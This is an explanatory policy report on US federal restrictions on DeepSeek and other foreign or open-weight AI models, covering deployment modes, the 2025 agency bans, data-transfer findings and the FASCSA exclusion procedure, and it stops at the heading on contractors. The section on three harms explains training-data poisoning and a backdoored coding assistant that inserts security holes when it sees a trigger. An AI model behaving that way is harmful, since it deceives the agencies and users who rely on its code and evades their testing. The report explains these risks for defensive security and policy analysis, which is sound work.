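# Restricting foreign and open-weight AI models in US federal systems: legal powers, security controls and the evidence on origin

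## What does it mean to use a foreign or open-weight model?

Since 2025 the United States government has restricted some foreign artificial intelligence on its own computers. The main target so far is DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, China, that makes language models (AI that reads and writes text). Several agencies blocked its app in 2025, and in October 2026 the government announced a wider ban (Gonzalez, 2026, *Washington bans DeepSeek from government agencies*). The worries behind these measures are that a foreign company will receive government information and that the model itself is unsafe wherever it runs. "Using DeepSeek" can mean several different things, and how far each worry applies depends on how a person uses the model.

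A language model consists of weights, which are numbers learned in training, and the code that runs them. A company that has trained a model can offer it as a hosted service, keeping the weights on its own servers and letting people reach the model through an app, a website or a programming interface (a channel through which other software sends it text). The company can also publish the weights, which makes the model open-weight. Anyone with enough computing power can then download the model and use it however they like, according to *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026). Most people download the files from a model hub, a website such as Hugging Face where companies and individuals post models. DeepSeek runs a hosted service and also publishes weights.

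"Foreign" and "open-weight" are separate properties. OpenAI's leading models are American and closed, Amazon's Ergo is American and open-weight, and DeepSeek's V4 is Chinese and open-weight.

Agencies could avoid Chinese models and lose little in most office work, since the strongest models are American hosted services. They would lose more where they need their own copy of the weights, for instance to run a model on a network with no internet connection or to retrain it on their own records, because the best downloadable models are Chinese. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes each open-weight model's score on an index of test results and counts back to the day when a publicly available closed model first reached that score. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, and the leading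 American one, Ergo, was 177 days behind.

On that measure, an agency that insists on American weights gives up about three months of progress, a modest loss. The American position was weaker until Amazon published Ergo's weights on December 1. Using a different index, the research group Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by four months on average in the first part of 2026, close to Raschka's figure for Kimi.

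### Four ways to use DeepSeek's model

DeepSeek no longer leads the open-weight field, but its models are available in every form a federal agency is likely to encounter. Suppose an agency analyst wants to use one to summarise documents.

The quickest way for an analyst to use a DeepSeek model is through the company's own app or website, which sends the company every prompt (the text the analyst types or uploads). DeepSeek (2026) states in its privacy policy that it collects, processes and stores personal data in China, including what users type, their IP addresses and their device identifiers. It may share that data with law enforcement agencies and other public authorities when it believes in good faith that it needs to. In its terms of use, DeepSeek (2026) also reserves the right to use de-identified prompts and answers to improve its technology. Users can prevent this by turning off a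 setting labelled "Improve the model for everyone", but their data still goes to China.

DeepSeek also controls which version of the model the analyst is using. Under the same terms, it may upgrade, modify or suspend the service, and it promises notice only where a change may greatly affect users' rights. An agency that tested the service in March could not be sure that the results still held in April, and it would have no copy of the earlier model for comparison.

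The analyst could instead use a copy that an American cloud company runs. Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out models from many developers through a service called Bedrock. It began offering DeepSeek-R1, the model that made DeepSeek famous in January 2025, from data centers in Virginia, Ohio and Oregon, according to AWS's *DeepSeek-R1 is available fully-managed in Amazon Bedrock* (2025). Prompts go to Amazon, not to DeepSeek. Amazon runs each developer's models in accounts that the developer cannot enter, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. In a guide for customers who want to restrict DeepSeek, AWS says it scans the software packages that hold the models for known vulnerabilities and cuts Bedrock's copies off from the network so that they cannot send customer data out.

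Amazon may keep some of what the analyst types, depending on the model and the customer's settings, according to AWS's *Data retention*. If a customer requires Amazon to store nothing, Bedrock will not run any model whose terms require storage. Amazon lists three models as requiring storage for human review, for up to 30 days, and all three are versions of Claude Fable, from the American company Anthropic. The privacy of a cloud copy therefore depends on the host's rules and the developer's conditions, and the developer's nationality is a poor guide to either. Amazon also decides which version it offers and when to replace it, and DeepSeek cannot alter Amazon's copy.

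A third option is for the agency to download the weights to a server it owns. Only the agency and whoever administers its machines can then see the prompts, and only the agency can change the model. Publication is irrevocable in practice, and Khawam (2026) starts from the developer's loss of control in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. That loss is an advantage for a wary agency, because the developer cannot alter the weights after the agency has tested them. However, the agency also doesn't receive corrections automatically. DeepSeek (2026) published a preview of V4 on April 24, 2026, and its release notes list five further releases between August and November. A server that holds the April files has none of those changes until someone at the agency installs them.

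Running the largest models this way requires substantial hardware. DeepSeek's V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, or weights, according to Willison (2026). At one byte each, they take up about 1.6 terabytes, far more than any single graphics processor holds in memory. An agency with modest hardware would look for a smaller model, which is often a derivative.

A derivative model is one that somebody has made from another model. Developers do this in several ways:

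- Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on new material, such as legal documents.
- Quantization compresses a model by storing each weight with less precision.
- Merging combines the weights of two or more models.
- Distillation trains a new model on another model's outputs. Amazon describes the distilled variants of DeepSeek-R1 as smaller models trained to mimic its behavior.

The analyst may well use a derivative without knowing it. An American software vendor might fine-tune DeepSeek's weights, build a document-summary product around the result and sell it to the agency under the vendor's own name. The vendor and any cloud company it rents from can then see the prompts, and the vendor can change the model whenever it updates the product. DeepSeek's privacy policy does not cover the data that outside developers collect from users of applications built on its platform,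 and it leaves those developers to publish their own policies. The agency should also ask whether the product contains a derivative at all, because some products sold under another company's name send each prompt to DeepSeek's servers through its programming interface.

This kind of ancestry is hard to trace, and it crosses borders in both directions. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* recounts that many Chinese laboratories first built their models on Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. Some of DeepSeek's own distilled releases began as Llama, and others began as Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. DeepSeek's terms of use also permit customers to train other models on its outputs, so a vendor can make a derivative without using DeepSeek's weights. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes a defense bill, then before the Senate,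 that would restrict models "substantially derived" from listed Chinese ones by any of the four methods above. It is not obvious how a contracting officer would establish that a model fits this description. For example, one way Amazon's guide suggests to find DeepSeek models in a customer's account is to search the records for "deepseek", which would miss a derivative with a new name.

### Three harms

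Much of the public argument about DeepSeek runs together three harms that need different remedies.

Any hosted service creates a risk that data will leave the agency. The risk depends on who operates the servers, where the servers are and which government can compel the operator to hand over data. It exists even if nothing is wrong with the model's weights. Data cannot leave this way if the agency runs the same model on a machine it controls.

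Model weights are only numbers, but the files they come in can also contain malicious code. Developers long saved weights in pickle, a Python format that can include instructions a computer runs when it opens the file. Some models also come with scripts that the user must run to load them. An attacker who plants code in either place can take over the machine, as with any infected download. Security staff know how to deal with this. They can read the scripts, scan the files, open them first on an isolated machine, and insist on a format such as safetensors, which stores the numbers without executable instructions.

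The model can also have learned harmful behavior in training. The usual scanning tools give little help because they look for suspicious instructions, and a model's weights contain none that they could recognize. Some harmful behavior is accidental, such as following malicious commands hidden in a document, but some may be deliberate. Poisoning means planting material in the training data to make the trained model misbehave. A backdoor is hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. For example, a backdoored coding assistant might normally write sound programs but insert a security hole whenever a prompt mentions a certain agency. Ordinary testing would miss this unless a tester happened to include the trigger. Researchers have deliberately built such models, and their experiments bear on whether a model's country of origin is good evidence of danger.

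| How the analyst uses the model | Data leaving the agency | Malicious code in model files | Harmful learned behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's app or website | Goes to DeepSeek, in China | No model files to open, though the app is itself software on the device | Possible, and DeepSeek can change the model at any time |
| US cloud company's copy | Goes to the cloud company | The cloud company must screen for it | Possible, and the same as in the published weights |
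| Weights on an agency server | Stays inside by default | The agency must screen for it | Possible, and the same as in the published weights |
| Vendor's product built on a derivative | Goes to the vendor and its suppliers | The vendor must screen for it | Possible, from the original model or from the vendor's changes |

Only the concern in the last column applies in every row. An American host keeps the analyst's documents from DeepSeek, but it still runs the weights that DeepSeek trained, so any backdoor in those weights would also be in the copy in Virginia.

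The table's columns are also less separate than they look. An AI agent, meaning a model with permission to run commands, browse the web or send messages, can send files elsewhere, unlike a model that only returns text to a person. Bad learned behavior in an agent could therefore cause a data leak even on the agency's own server, which is a good reason to control network connections as well as the choice of model.

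To judge the risk of learned behavior, an agency would like to know the model's provenance, meaning who made it, what they made it from and who has handled it since. The available records are usually incomplete. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the full account of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. There are exceptions, such as a Swiss public consortium that, according to the same publication, released weights, data and training code together. For most open-weight models, though, an outsider can inspect the weights but must rely on the developer's account of what went into them. Buyers of closed American models are in no better position, since they generally get neither the data nor the weights.

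### Which part of the government, and who approves

Federal rules on AI depend on whose system it is. For supply-chain bans, Congress split the executive branch into three groups. Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) explains that the Department of Homeland Security can issue orders for civilian agencies, the Department of Defense for defense agencies, and the Director of National Intelligence for intelligence agencies. Civilian agencies include the Treasury, the Department of Agriculture and NASA. The groups overlap in places. For example, the National Security Agency is an intelligence agency within the Defense Department.

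A second division, between national security systems and other federal systems, applies across these three. A national security system is one that handles classified information or whose function involves intelligence, the command of military forces, weapons, codes and ciphers, or work critical to a military or intelligence mission. Separate security rules govern these systems. The label depends on what the system does, whichever department owns it. Congress left routine administrative systems, such as payroll, out of the mission-critical category even when the military runs them, while the Department of Energy, a civilian agency, operates national security systems because it looks after nuclear weapons. Homeland Security's 2026 order against DeepSeek does not cover the national security systems of civilian agencies, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek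 AI* (2026).

Even without a ban, a federal agency needs a senior official to grant an authorization to operate before it can use a new system. This is a formal decision to run the system and accept the risk that remains. The people responsible for the system first describe it and choose security controls, for most systems from a catalogue that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes. Assessors check whether the controls work, and the official reads their findings and then approves the system, refuses it or sets conditions. For cloud services, a government-wide program named FedRAMP lets one agency reuse the security assessment that another has relied on.

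The authorizing official approves a whole system, and the model is one component of it. An analyst who opens DeepSeek's app on a personal phone is using something no federal official has authorized. An engineer who copies model weights onto an approved server changes an approved system, and the agency must decide whether to reassess it. A vendor that replaces the model inside an approved product may make just as large a change, and the agency may never learn of it unless the contract requires notice. In all of these cases, the authorizing official has wide discretion over how much risk to accept. An exclusion order removes that discretion for the products it covers, unless the agency obtains an exception.

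## What did federal agencies ban in 2025, and what had DeepSeek's service been shown to do?

Between January 24 and January 31, 2025, the Navy, the Pentagon's network agency, the House of Representatives and NASA either told their people not to use DeepSeek or cut off access to it. The Commerce and Energy departments did the same by the end of March. Each acted as the owner of its own computers and networks, and none excluded DeepSeek as a supplier under procurement law.

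An agency needs no special power to ban DeepSeek from its own systems. Federal law makes the head of each agency responsible for the security of its information and systems, so the agency can decide what staff install, remove apps from its phones and block websites on its network. It can do so within hours, without making a finding against the supplier or hearing its side. However, such a rule binds only that agency's staff and machines, plus any contractors whose contracts include it, and the agency can withdraw it just as quickly. Homeland Security instead issued its October 2026 order under a supply-chain statute, and the order covers purchases across the civilian agencies, as Yonhap's *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) reported.

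### The restrictions and their wording

The Navy acted first, telling personnel in a January 24 email to refrain from "downloading, installing, or using the DeepSeek model in any capacity", for work or personal tasks. According to Inside Global Tech, a blog by lawyers at Covington, the reason was security and ethical concerns about the model's "origin and usage". Read literally, the email covers running a copy of the weights on a computer with no internet connection, and even using the model on a sailor's own laptop at home.

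The Navy soon said that people had misread the email. A spokesman, Commander Tim Hawkins, told Stars and Stripes (2025) that it was a reminder of a standing ban on "publicly accessible, open-source AI programs or systems", with DeepSeek as the latest example. That guidance, from September 2023, warned against using AI in operations until the security requirements had been worked out and approved for a controlled environment. By the Navy's account, then, the rule applied to unapproved public tools in general rather than Chinese models in particular. It would also cover an American open-weight model, and it left room for approval.

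The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs the Pentagon's networks, blocked DeepSeek's website late on January 28. By then, employees had been connecting to Chinese servers from work computers for at least two days, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon workers used DeepSeek’s chatbot for days before block* (2025). The next day, some users saw a "Website Blocked" notice while others could still reach the site.

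The Pentagon's block on DeepSeek's website did not remove copies already on its network. Military personnel had started downloading an earlier DeepSeek release onto their workstations in the fall of 2024, and security teams raised no concern because the connection to China wasn't clear to them. After the January rush, some of the military services began searching individual machines for code from Chinese chatbots and removing it. In the same week as the block and the searches, thousands of Defense Department staff were using DeepSeek through Ask Sage, an authorized platform that did not connect them directly to Chinese servers, according to its chief executive.

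The Chief Administrative Officer of the House of Representatives, which is not an agency, sets the rules for House equipment. Around January 30, that office told staff that DeepSeek was "unauthorized for official House use" and barred them from installing it on House phones, computers and tablets. Devices that already had it would have restricted access to House systems until users uninstalled it, according to California Insider's *House Offices Warned to Not Use DeepSeek*. The office said that "threat actors" were already exploiting DeepSeek to deliver malicious software. That wording describes a danger from third parties, probably people using DeepSeek's sudden fame to spread malware, as they could with any popular download. In 2023, the office had used the same authority to limit House offices to the paid version of ChatGPT, an American product, partly for its privacy features, according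 to Axios' *Scoop* (2023).

On January 31, NASA's chief AI officer told all personnel in a memo that DeepSeek "and its products and services" were not authorized for use with NASA's data or on government-issued devices and networks. NASA's security center also blocked access. The stated reason was that DeepSeek's servers "operate outside of the United States", according to CNBC's *NASA becomes latest federal agency to block China’s DeepSeek* (2025). DeepSeek's published weights are presumably one of its products, so the rule seems to cover a copy on NASA's own server, even though the stated reason doesn't apply to that copy.

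Bureaus of the Commerce Department sent their staff a similar message in early 2025. Freifeld (2025), in *US Commerce department bureaus ban China's DeepSeek on government devices, sources say*, quotes an email that "broadly prohibited" access to DeepSeek on government equipment and told staff not to download, view or access any "applications, desktop apps or websites related to DeepSeek". An employee who downloaded the weights from DeepSeek's page on Hugging Face would arguably have visited a related website. It is much less clear whether the email covered someone who received the files from a colleague.

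The Energy Department seems to have gone furthest. It sent its chief information officers a memorandum on DeepSeek on March 28, and on April 17 it directed the contractor that runs Idaho National Laboratory to implement the memorandum. Wilcox (2025), in *Department of Energy Guidance on DeepSeek Flow-Down Requirements*, then extended the requirement to the laboratory's subcontractors and their own subcontractors. These companies had to report any DeepSeek product on the department's equipment or on a device that could reach its network. Wilcox wrote that personal use on other devices was not the department's concern.

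The rule then spread through research funding. The University of Idaho, which does research for the department, blocked DeepSeek on its networks and computers in August. Ewart and Nomura (2025), in *DeepSeek Access Restrictions Memo August 2025*, told employees that the department's guidance prohibited DeepSeek products, "including downloadable 'open weights' AI models". The prohibition applied to equipment that the department owned or had paid for, and to anything connected to its networks, even indirectly. That is a university's description of a federal document, but it is the plainest sign that a 2025 restriction reached weights by name. Ewart, the university's chief information officer, gave a reason that concerns only the hosted service. He told The Argonaut's *University of Idaho bans DeepSeek on campus* (2025) that anything typed into the online model "becomes part of that model" and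 that the university then loses control of it. (A prompt affects a model only if the developer later trains on it, but the loss of control is real either way.)

| Body | Date in 2025 | App and website | Weights on the body's own machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navy | January 24 | Bars both | The email bars them; the 2023 guidance allows for approval |
| DISA | January 28 | Blocks the website | Does not cover them, though some services removed downloads |
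| House | About January 30 | Bars the app from House devices and all official use | Probably bars them for official use |
| NASA | January 31 | Bars and blocks both | Probably bars them, as a DeepSeek product |
| Commerce bureaus | By March | Bars both | Unclear |
| Energy | March 28 | Bars both | Bars them by name, on the university's account |

The NASA and Energy rules come closest to covering the company, since they extend to DeepSeek's products generally. The wording quoted here doesn't address derivatives that vendors sell under other names. The technical controls would have missed these too, because web filters detect addresses and device-management software detects installed apps, and a file of weights on a server is neither. The wider rules therefore relied on staff knowing what they had and reporting it, and the Pentagon's experience in 2024 suggests that staff often didn't know.

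### The bills and the TikTok model

In early February 2025 Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Darin LaHood, a Republican, proposed the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act, which would have replaced these separate bans with one rule. ABC News' *House lawmakers push to ban AI app DeepSeek from US government devices* compared the proposal to the existing policy on TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. Congress had passed the No TikTok on Government Devices Act in December 2022, giving the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies are run, 60 days to write standards requiring agencies to remove TikTok from their information technology. The law also covered any successor from TikTok's owner, ByteDance, and made exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research.

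The Senate's DeepSeek bill follows the same pattern, judging by the summary in Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*. It covers the DeepSeek application and any successor application or service from High-Flyer, the Hangzhou hedge fund behind DeepSeek, or from an entity High-Flyer owns. OMB again gets 60 days, and the exceptions are the same. Agencies that use an exception must document how they reduce the risk.

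This pattern suits TikTok better than DeepSeek. Nobody can download TikTok and run it without ByteDance, so a law about an app and its successors covers everything of concern. DeepSeek gives its weights away, and a file of weights may not be an "application or service". An agency lawyer could reasonably conclude that the bill does not cover a copy on the agency's own server. High-Flyer also might not own DeepSeek in the sense the bill requires. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported in April 2025 that a partnership controlled by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, holds 99% of the company. If so, High-Flyer, which Liang also founded, is DeepSeek's sister company.

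The sponsors' main argument was about data theft. In February, Gottheimer said there was "deeply disturbing evidence" that the Chinese Communist Party was using DeepSeek to steal Americans' sensitive data. In March, he and Rep. Darin LaHood urged state governors to ban the app. The announcement from LaHood's office, *LaHood, Gottheimer Urge U.S. Governors to Ban DeepSeek from Government Devices*, said only that the party "could use" DeepSeek in this way, which is the claim the public evidence supports.

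Texas, New York and Virginia had barred DeepSeek from state devices by February 11, without waiting for Congress. Inside Global Tech warned that regulators could extend a federal ban to every federal contractor, including sellers of ordinary commercial goods, who would then have to work out which of their devices it covered. In June two senators proposed the No Adversarial AI Act, which would replace bans on named apps with a list of AI from foreign adversaries.

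### Where users' data went

DeepSeek's privacy policy already disclosed that the company stored users' data in China, so regulators and security researchers looked at who else received the data and how well the company protected it.

The strongest evidence comes from South Korea, whose data protection regulator could demand answers from the company. The regulator began investigating in February 2025, and DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app there. On April 24 the regulator announced that DeepSeek had sent information about users' devices, networks and apps to another Chinese company, Beijing Volcano Engine Technology. DeepSeek had also sent what users typed into the chatbot, according to ABS-CBN's *S. Korea says DeepSeek transferred data to Chinese company without consent*.

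Volcano Engine is a cloud provider affiliated with ByteDance. DeepSeek replied that Volcano Engine was a separate legal entity from ByteDance and that the transfers helped improve security and the user experience. The regulator answered that neither purpose required sending whole prompts, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025). DeepSeek had stopped sending them on April 10.

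DeepSeek conceded that it had given too little thought to Korean data law. The Korean regulator recommended that it delete the prompts already sent to Volcano Engine and appoint a representative in Korea, according to Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025). The regulator also found that DeepSeek had no age check at registration, although the company said it did not collect data from children under 14. By April 28 DeepSeek had published a revised privacy policy in Korean and resumed downloads, though it only partly accepted the recommendations, according to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*.

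When Italy's regulator asked DeepSeek in January 2025 how it handled data, the company said that European Union law did not apply to it, and Italy banned the service on January 30 (*DeepSeek One Year Later*, 2026).

The Korean case established that DeepSeek passed users' prompts to another Chinese company without their consent. It did not establish that the Chinese state received them. For that step, critics rely on Chinese law:

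- The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires every organization and citizen to support and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they learn of it.
- The Cybersecurity Law, in force since the same year, requires network operators to give technical help to the police and state security agencies when these protect national security or investigate crimes.
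- The Data Security Law of 2021 requires organizations to cooperate when those agencies collect data for such purposes. It also forbids them to give data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official approval.

American companies must also obey lawful demands from their government, but a federal agency has much less reason to worry about those because it is part of that government. With DeepSeek, the demand would come from a rival state, probably in secret, and the company would have little chance of resisting it in court. The Chinese laws are enough to make the hosted service unsuitable for government information, because an agency can't wait for proof that someone has read its documents. But they show only what the Chinese government could obtain, and none of the investigators discussed here reported catching it taking data.

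China's foreign ministry said in February 2025 that the government had never required companies to collect or store data illegally and never would. This does little to address the concern, which is about requests that Chinese law permits. In April, when asked about the Korean findings, Beijing said it was not familiar with the "specific situation".

Feroot Security, a Canadian firm, found a deliberately obscured script on the login page of DeepSeek's website. Once deciphered, the script pointed to identity-checking systems belonging to China Mobile, a state-owned telecommunications company that American regulators had barred from operating in the United States. Tau (2025) had two academic experts, Joel Reardon and Serge Egelman, check the code independently for *Researchers link DeepSeek’s chatbot to Chinese Mobile*, and both confirmed the link. Neither they nor Feroot saw any data go to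 China Mobile when they tested logins from North America. Reardon thought the code probably became active for some users or login methods.

That is consistent with an ordinary feature for logging in with a Chinese phone number, though the tests can't rule out something worse. DeepSeek and China Mobile did not answer Tau's questions, and nobody in this investigation examined the mobile app. The House select committee presented the code as a channel through which Americans' data reached networks under Chinese state control. The evidence better supports the committee's statement elsewhere in its report that the extent of any transmission was unconfirmed.

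### How well DeepSeek protected the data

The app and the servers also had ordinary security flaws, which could expose users to people with no connection to the Chinese government.

The American app-testing company NowSecure (2025) ran DeepSeek's iPhone app on real devices, watched its network traffic and took apart its code. The app had switched off Apple's built-in protection against sending sensitive data unencrypted, and it sent some registration and device details without encryption. It encrypted some data with an obsolete cipher and stored the key in the program, where anyone who takes the app apart can find it. NowSecure also recovered a username and password from a file on the phone, though an attacker would generally need the unlocked phone to do the same.

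NowSecure's summary describes a broader encryption failure than its details show. The unencrypted messages carried facts such as the phone's language and operating system, while the chat itself used encrypted connections, according to NowSecure's list of the addresses the app contacted. On this evidence, an eavesdropper could learn about a user's device but could not simply read the conversation. NowSecure sells app testing and has an interest in alarming results, but IT staff at a Canadian university independently confirmed the missing encryption, according to the University of Waterloo's *DeepSeek app security and privacy weaknesses* (2025).

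Device details still matter to a government. NowSecure gives the example of two people who ask the chatbot the same question about nanoparticles. One looks like a student writing a paper, while the other is using a new iPad on FirstNet, the American network for emergency services. A foreign intelligence service might well want to know more about the second person. Many apps collect similar details, as NowSecure acknowledges, and the apps' owners often sell them.

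The app also sent data to Volcano Engine, the company also named in the Korean case. NowSecure looked up one of the addresses involved and found a server in the United States registered to an American telecommunications company. An agency that blocked only traffic to Chinese addresses would have let that traffic through.

The most serious lapse was a database on DeepSeek's own servers that required no password. Wiz, a cloud-security company, found it in late January 2025 within minutes of checking what outsiders could reach. Its researchers could run commands on the database and list its contents through an ordinary web browser. One table held more than a million log entries going back to January 6, including users' chats in plain text and secret keys for DeepSeek's systems.

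Wiz reported the problem and DeepSeek promptly fixed it. The researchers ran no intrusive commands, so they didn't test how much further an attacker could have gone, and they didn't report whether anyone else had found the database first. The mistake reflects a young company growing faster than its security team, and companies in any country make it. For an agency, the cause matters less than the exposure, because anyone who found the database could read any employee chats stored in that table.

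### What carries over to an isolated server

All of this evidence concerns DeepSeek's app, website and servers, and an agency with the weights on an isolated machine uses none of them.

| Finding | What remains on an isolated agency server |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek stores prompts in China, within reach of Chinese law | Nothing. DeepSeek cannot hand over prompts it never receives |
| DeepSeek sent prompts to Volcano Engine | Nothing |
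| The iPhone app leaks device details and stores passwords badly | Nothing from DeepSeek's app. The agency must test whatever interface it builds |
| The website's login page contains China Mobile code | Nothing. The agency uses its own login |
| DeepSeek left a database of chats open | DeepSeek holds none of the agency's chats, but the agency could leave its own logs open |
| The chatbot censors political topics | The service's filter disappears, but whatever the model learned in training stays |

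NowSecure also distinguished between the app and the model in February 2025. It told companies and agencies to remove the app at once, but suggested that those who wanted DeepSeek's model could run it themselves or use a copy hosted by a company such as Microsoft. It added that the model's built-in censorship would remain unless someone customized the model.

The select committee's report blurs the distinction between DeepSeek's hosted service and its model weights. The committee did little technical testing of its own and relied on the outside research described above, other published work and meetings with American AI companies. One of its four conclusions about DeepSeek was that the app sends Americans' data to China, which is true only of the hosted service. The committee also judged it highly likely that DeepSeek had trained its model on the outputs of American models in breach of their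 terms, and said that the company appeared to rely on advanced American chips, many of them under export restrictions. These last two conclusions concern how DeepSeek built the model. They may justify penalties against the company, but they don't make the weights more dangerous to an agency that runs them.

Of the committee's conclusions about DeepSeek, only the one about censorship still applies when an agency runs the weights on its own server. The committee cited a report that DeepSeek's chatbot altered or suppressed its answers on 85% of politically sensitive topics, and it described two mechanisms. A filter on the service deletes some answers before the user sees them, and the model itself slants others. The 85% figure combines the two, so it doesn't show how much slant an agency would get from the weights alone. Researchers have since tested the weights directly. Slant matters much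 more to an analyst who summarizes reports about Taiwan than to one who sorts invoices.

Based on these findings, the committee recommended that the government stop buying any AI model of Chinese origin and keep such models off government devices. Its evidence on data flows supports banning the hosted service, but not model weights that transmit no data.

The wider rule still has a practical argument in its favor. A security office can quickly check whether a phone has DeepSeek's app, but it takes far more work to confirm that a copy of the weights is cut off from the internet and will stay that way after the next software update. In January 2025, staff were already logging in to Chinese servers and nobody was sure who had downloaded what, so an agency could sensibly tell everyone to stop and sort out the exceptions later. Both the Senate bill and the University of Idaho's memo provide for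 exceptions, and an isolated research server is an obvious candidate.

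## How does the government exclude a supplier as a supply-chain risk?

The device bans of 2025 each covered the staff and machines of one agency. To keep a supplier out of contracts across many agencies, an official has to use a supply-chain law, which requires a written case against the supplier and normally gives it a chance to respond. The main law is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), which Homeland Security used against DeepSeek in October 2026. FASCSA also gives each agency head a narrower power, and the defense secretary has another under a separate law.

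These laws depend less on nationality than the debate about DeepSeek might suggest. Congress barred FASCSA orders based on foreign ownership alone, and in 2026 the Pentagon used both narrower powers against Anthropic, an American company.

### From Kaspersky to a standing procedure

In September 2017 the Department of Homeland Security told civilian agencies to remove software made by Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company. The agencies had 30 days to find it, 60 to plan its removal and 90 to begin removing it. Antivirus software can read almost every file on a computer, and the department feared that the Russian government could exploit that access with or without Kaspersky's help.

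The directive covered only civilian agencies and addressed the software on their systems, not purchasing. Congress banned Kaspersky by name across the government that December, but passing a separate law for every doubtful supplier was impractical. FASCSA, enacted on December 21, 2018, created a standing procedure.

### From referral to order

FASCSA set up the Federal Acquisition Security Council (FASC), which investigates suppliers and recommends orders but cannot issue them. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 41—Public Contracts*, a senior official from the Office of Management and Budget chairs the council. The other members come from the General Services Administration (which runs much of the government's shared purchasing), the departments of Homeland Security, Justice, Defense and Commerce, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The members include specialists from the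 FBI, the National Security Agency and NIST.

The Federal Acquisition Security Council finalized its procedural rules in August 2021. A case can begin when a council member refers a supplier or when the head of any agency asks in writing for a review. The council can also act on information from anyone it finds credible, so a private security firm that discovered a backdoor in a model could start the process.

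The council then weighs the factors listed in its regulation, available in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal rules. Several concern what the product does, what data and system privileges it has, where agencies use it, how secure its own supply chain is, and whether it sends data abroad. Others concern the effect on government missions and whether anyone could reduce the risk without a ban. The council must also consider how credible its information is.

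Foreign control is one factor. To assess it, the council can look at whether a foreign government owns or influences the supplier, whether the United States regards that country as an adversary, and where the supplier has its offices and laboratories. It can also look at the staff's personal ties to a foreign government and the laws of the countries where the supplier operates.

DeepSeek's hosted service does badly on many of these factors. The factor about sending data abroad does not apply to a copy of the weights on an isolated server. The factors about foreign control and the product's integrity still apply, but the council would need different evidence for them.

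If the council recommends an order, it must identify the supplier or product, summarize any risk assessment it relied on, and explain which less intrusive measures it considered and why they would not be enough. The supplier then receives a notice with the council's criteria and as much of the evidence as national security allows, according to the U.S. Code. It has 30 days to submit information and argument against the recommendation. Where practicable, the council also describes steps the supplier could take to get the recommendation withdrawn. The notice stays confidential until an official issues an order, so the supplier's customers may not know about the case until then.

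The Secretary of Homeland Security, the Secretary of Defense or the Director of National Intelligence then reviews the recommendation and the supplier's reply, and may issue an order for their own group of agencies. The defense secretary's orders can also cover national security systems at civilian agencies, except those that hold "sensitive compartmented information", the government's term for its most closely held intelligence. The Director of National Intelligence issues any orders for those systems.

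None of the three officials who can issue exclusion orders can ban a supplier across the whole government alone. If all three issue orders that together amount to a government-wide ban, the General Services Administration helps remove the supplier from the catalogues and shared contracts that agencies use to buy.

An exclusion order bars a supplier or product from future purchases, while a removal order requires agencies to take a product off their systems. Downloading an open-weight model for free may not count as a purchase, so an agency needs a removal order to be sure of covering downloaded copies.

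Agencies must comply with an order, but they can ask the issuing official for an exception, for example if the product is essential to a mission or they can control the risk another way. Officials must review every order at least once a year and can rescind it.

A supplier named in an order has 60 days to petition the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, and cannot sue elsewhere. Under the *Strengthening and Enhancing Cyber-capabilities by Utilizing Risk Exposure Technology Act*, which contains FASCSA, the court can set aside an order that is arbitrary, unconstitutional, beyond the official's authority, procedurally defective or without substantial support in the record (compilation by the U.S. House Office of the Legislative Counsel). The government can show the judges classified evidence that the supplier never sees.

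### What the government has to show

Congress defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "any person may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data ..." a covered article at any stage from design to retirement. The person must do this "so as to surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" the article's operation or the information on it. Covered articles include information technology, cloud services, telecommunications equipment, and software or services that contain embedded information technology. A hosted AI service is clearly covered, and downloaded weights probably count as software, though Congress did not mention them.

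The word "may" means that the government has to show a danger but does not have to prove that anyone has acted. "Any person" covers Americans as well as foreigners, and the person does not have to be the supplier, so an honest company could pose a supply-chain risk if a hostile government can tamper with its product.

It is harder to determine whether the statute requires bad intent. Congress put "maliciously" before only one of the verbs, so a court has to decide whether "otherwise manipulate" also implies bad motives, and the answer to that question decided the Anthropic case.

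The definition covers hosted services and downloaded weights in different ways. The operator of a hosted service can "extract data", and the evidence on DeepSeek's app, website and servers is directly relevant to that risk. With weights on an isolated server, the obvious risk is a backdoor, which the phrase "maliciously introduce unwanted function" fairly describes.

Congress also barred exclusion or removal orders "based solely on the fact of foreign ownership" of a supplier that is otherwise qualified for federal contracts. An order based only on the fact that a Chinese company made a model would therefore be legally weak. But officials can meet this requirement fairly easily by also citing the supplier's legal duties to a foreign state, its links to that state's officials, or a record of sending data abroad. Public sources already document DeepSeek's legal duties to the Chinese state and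 its record of sending data abroad.

### What contractors must do

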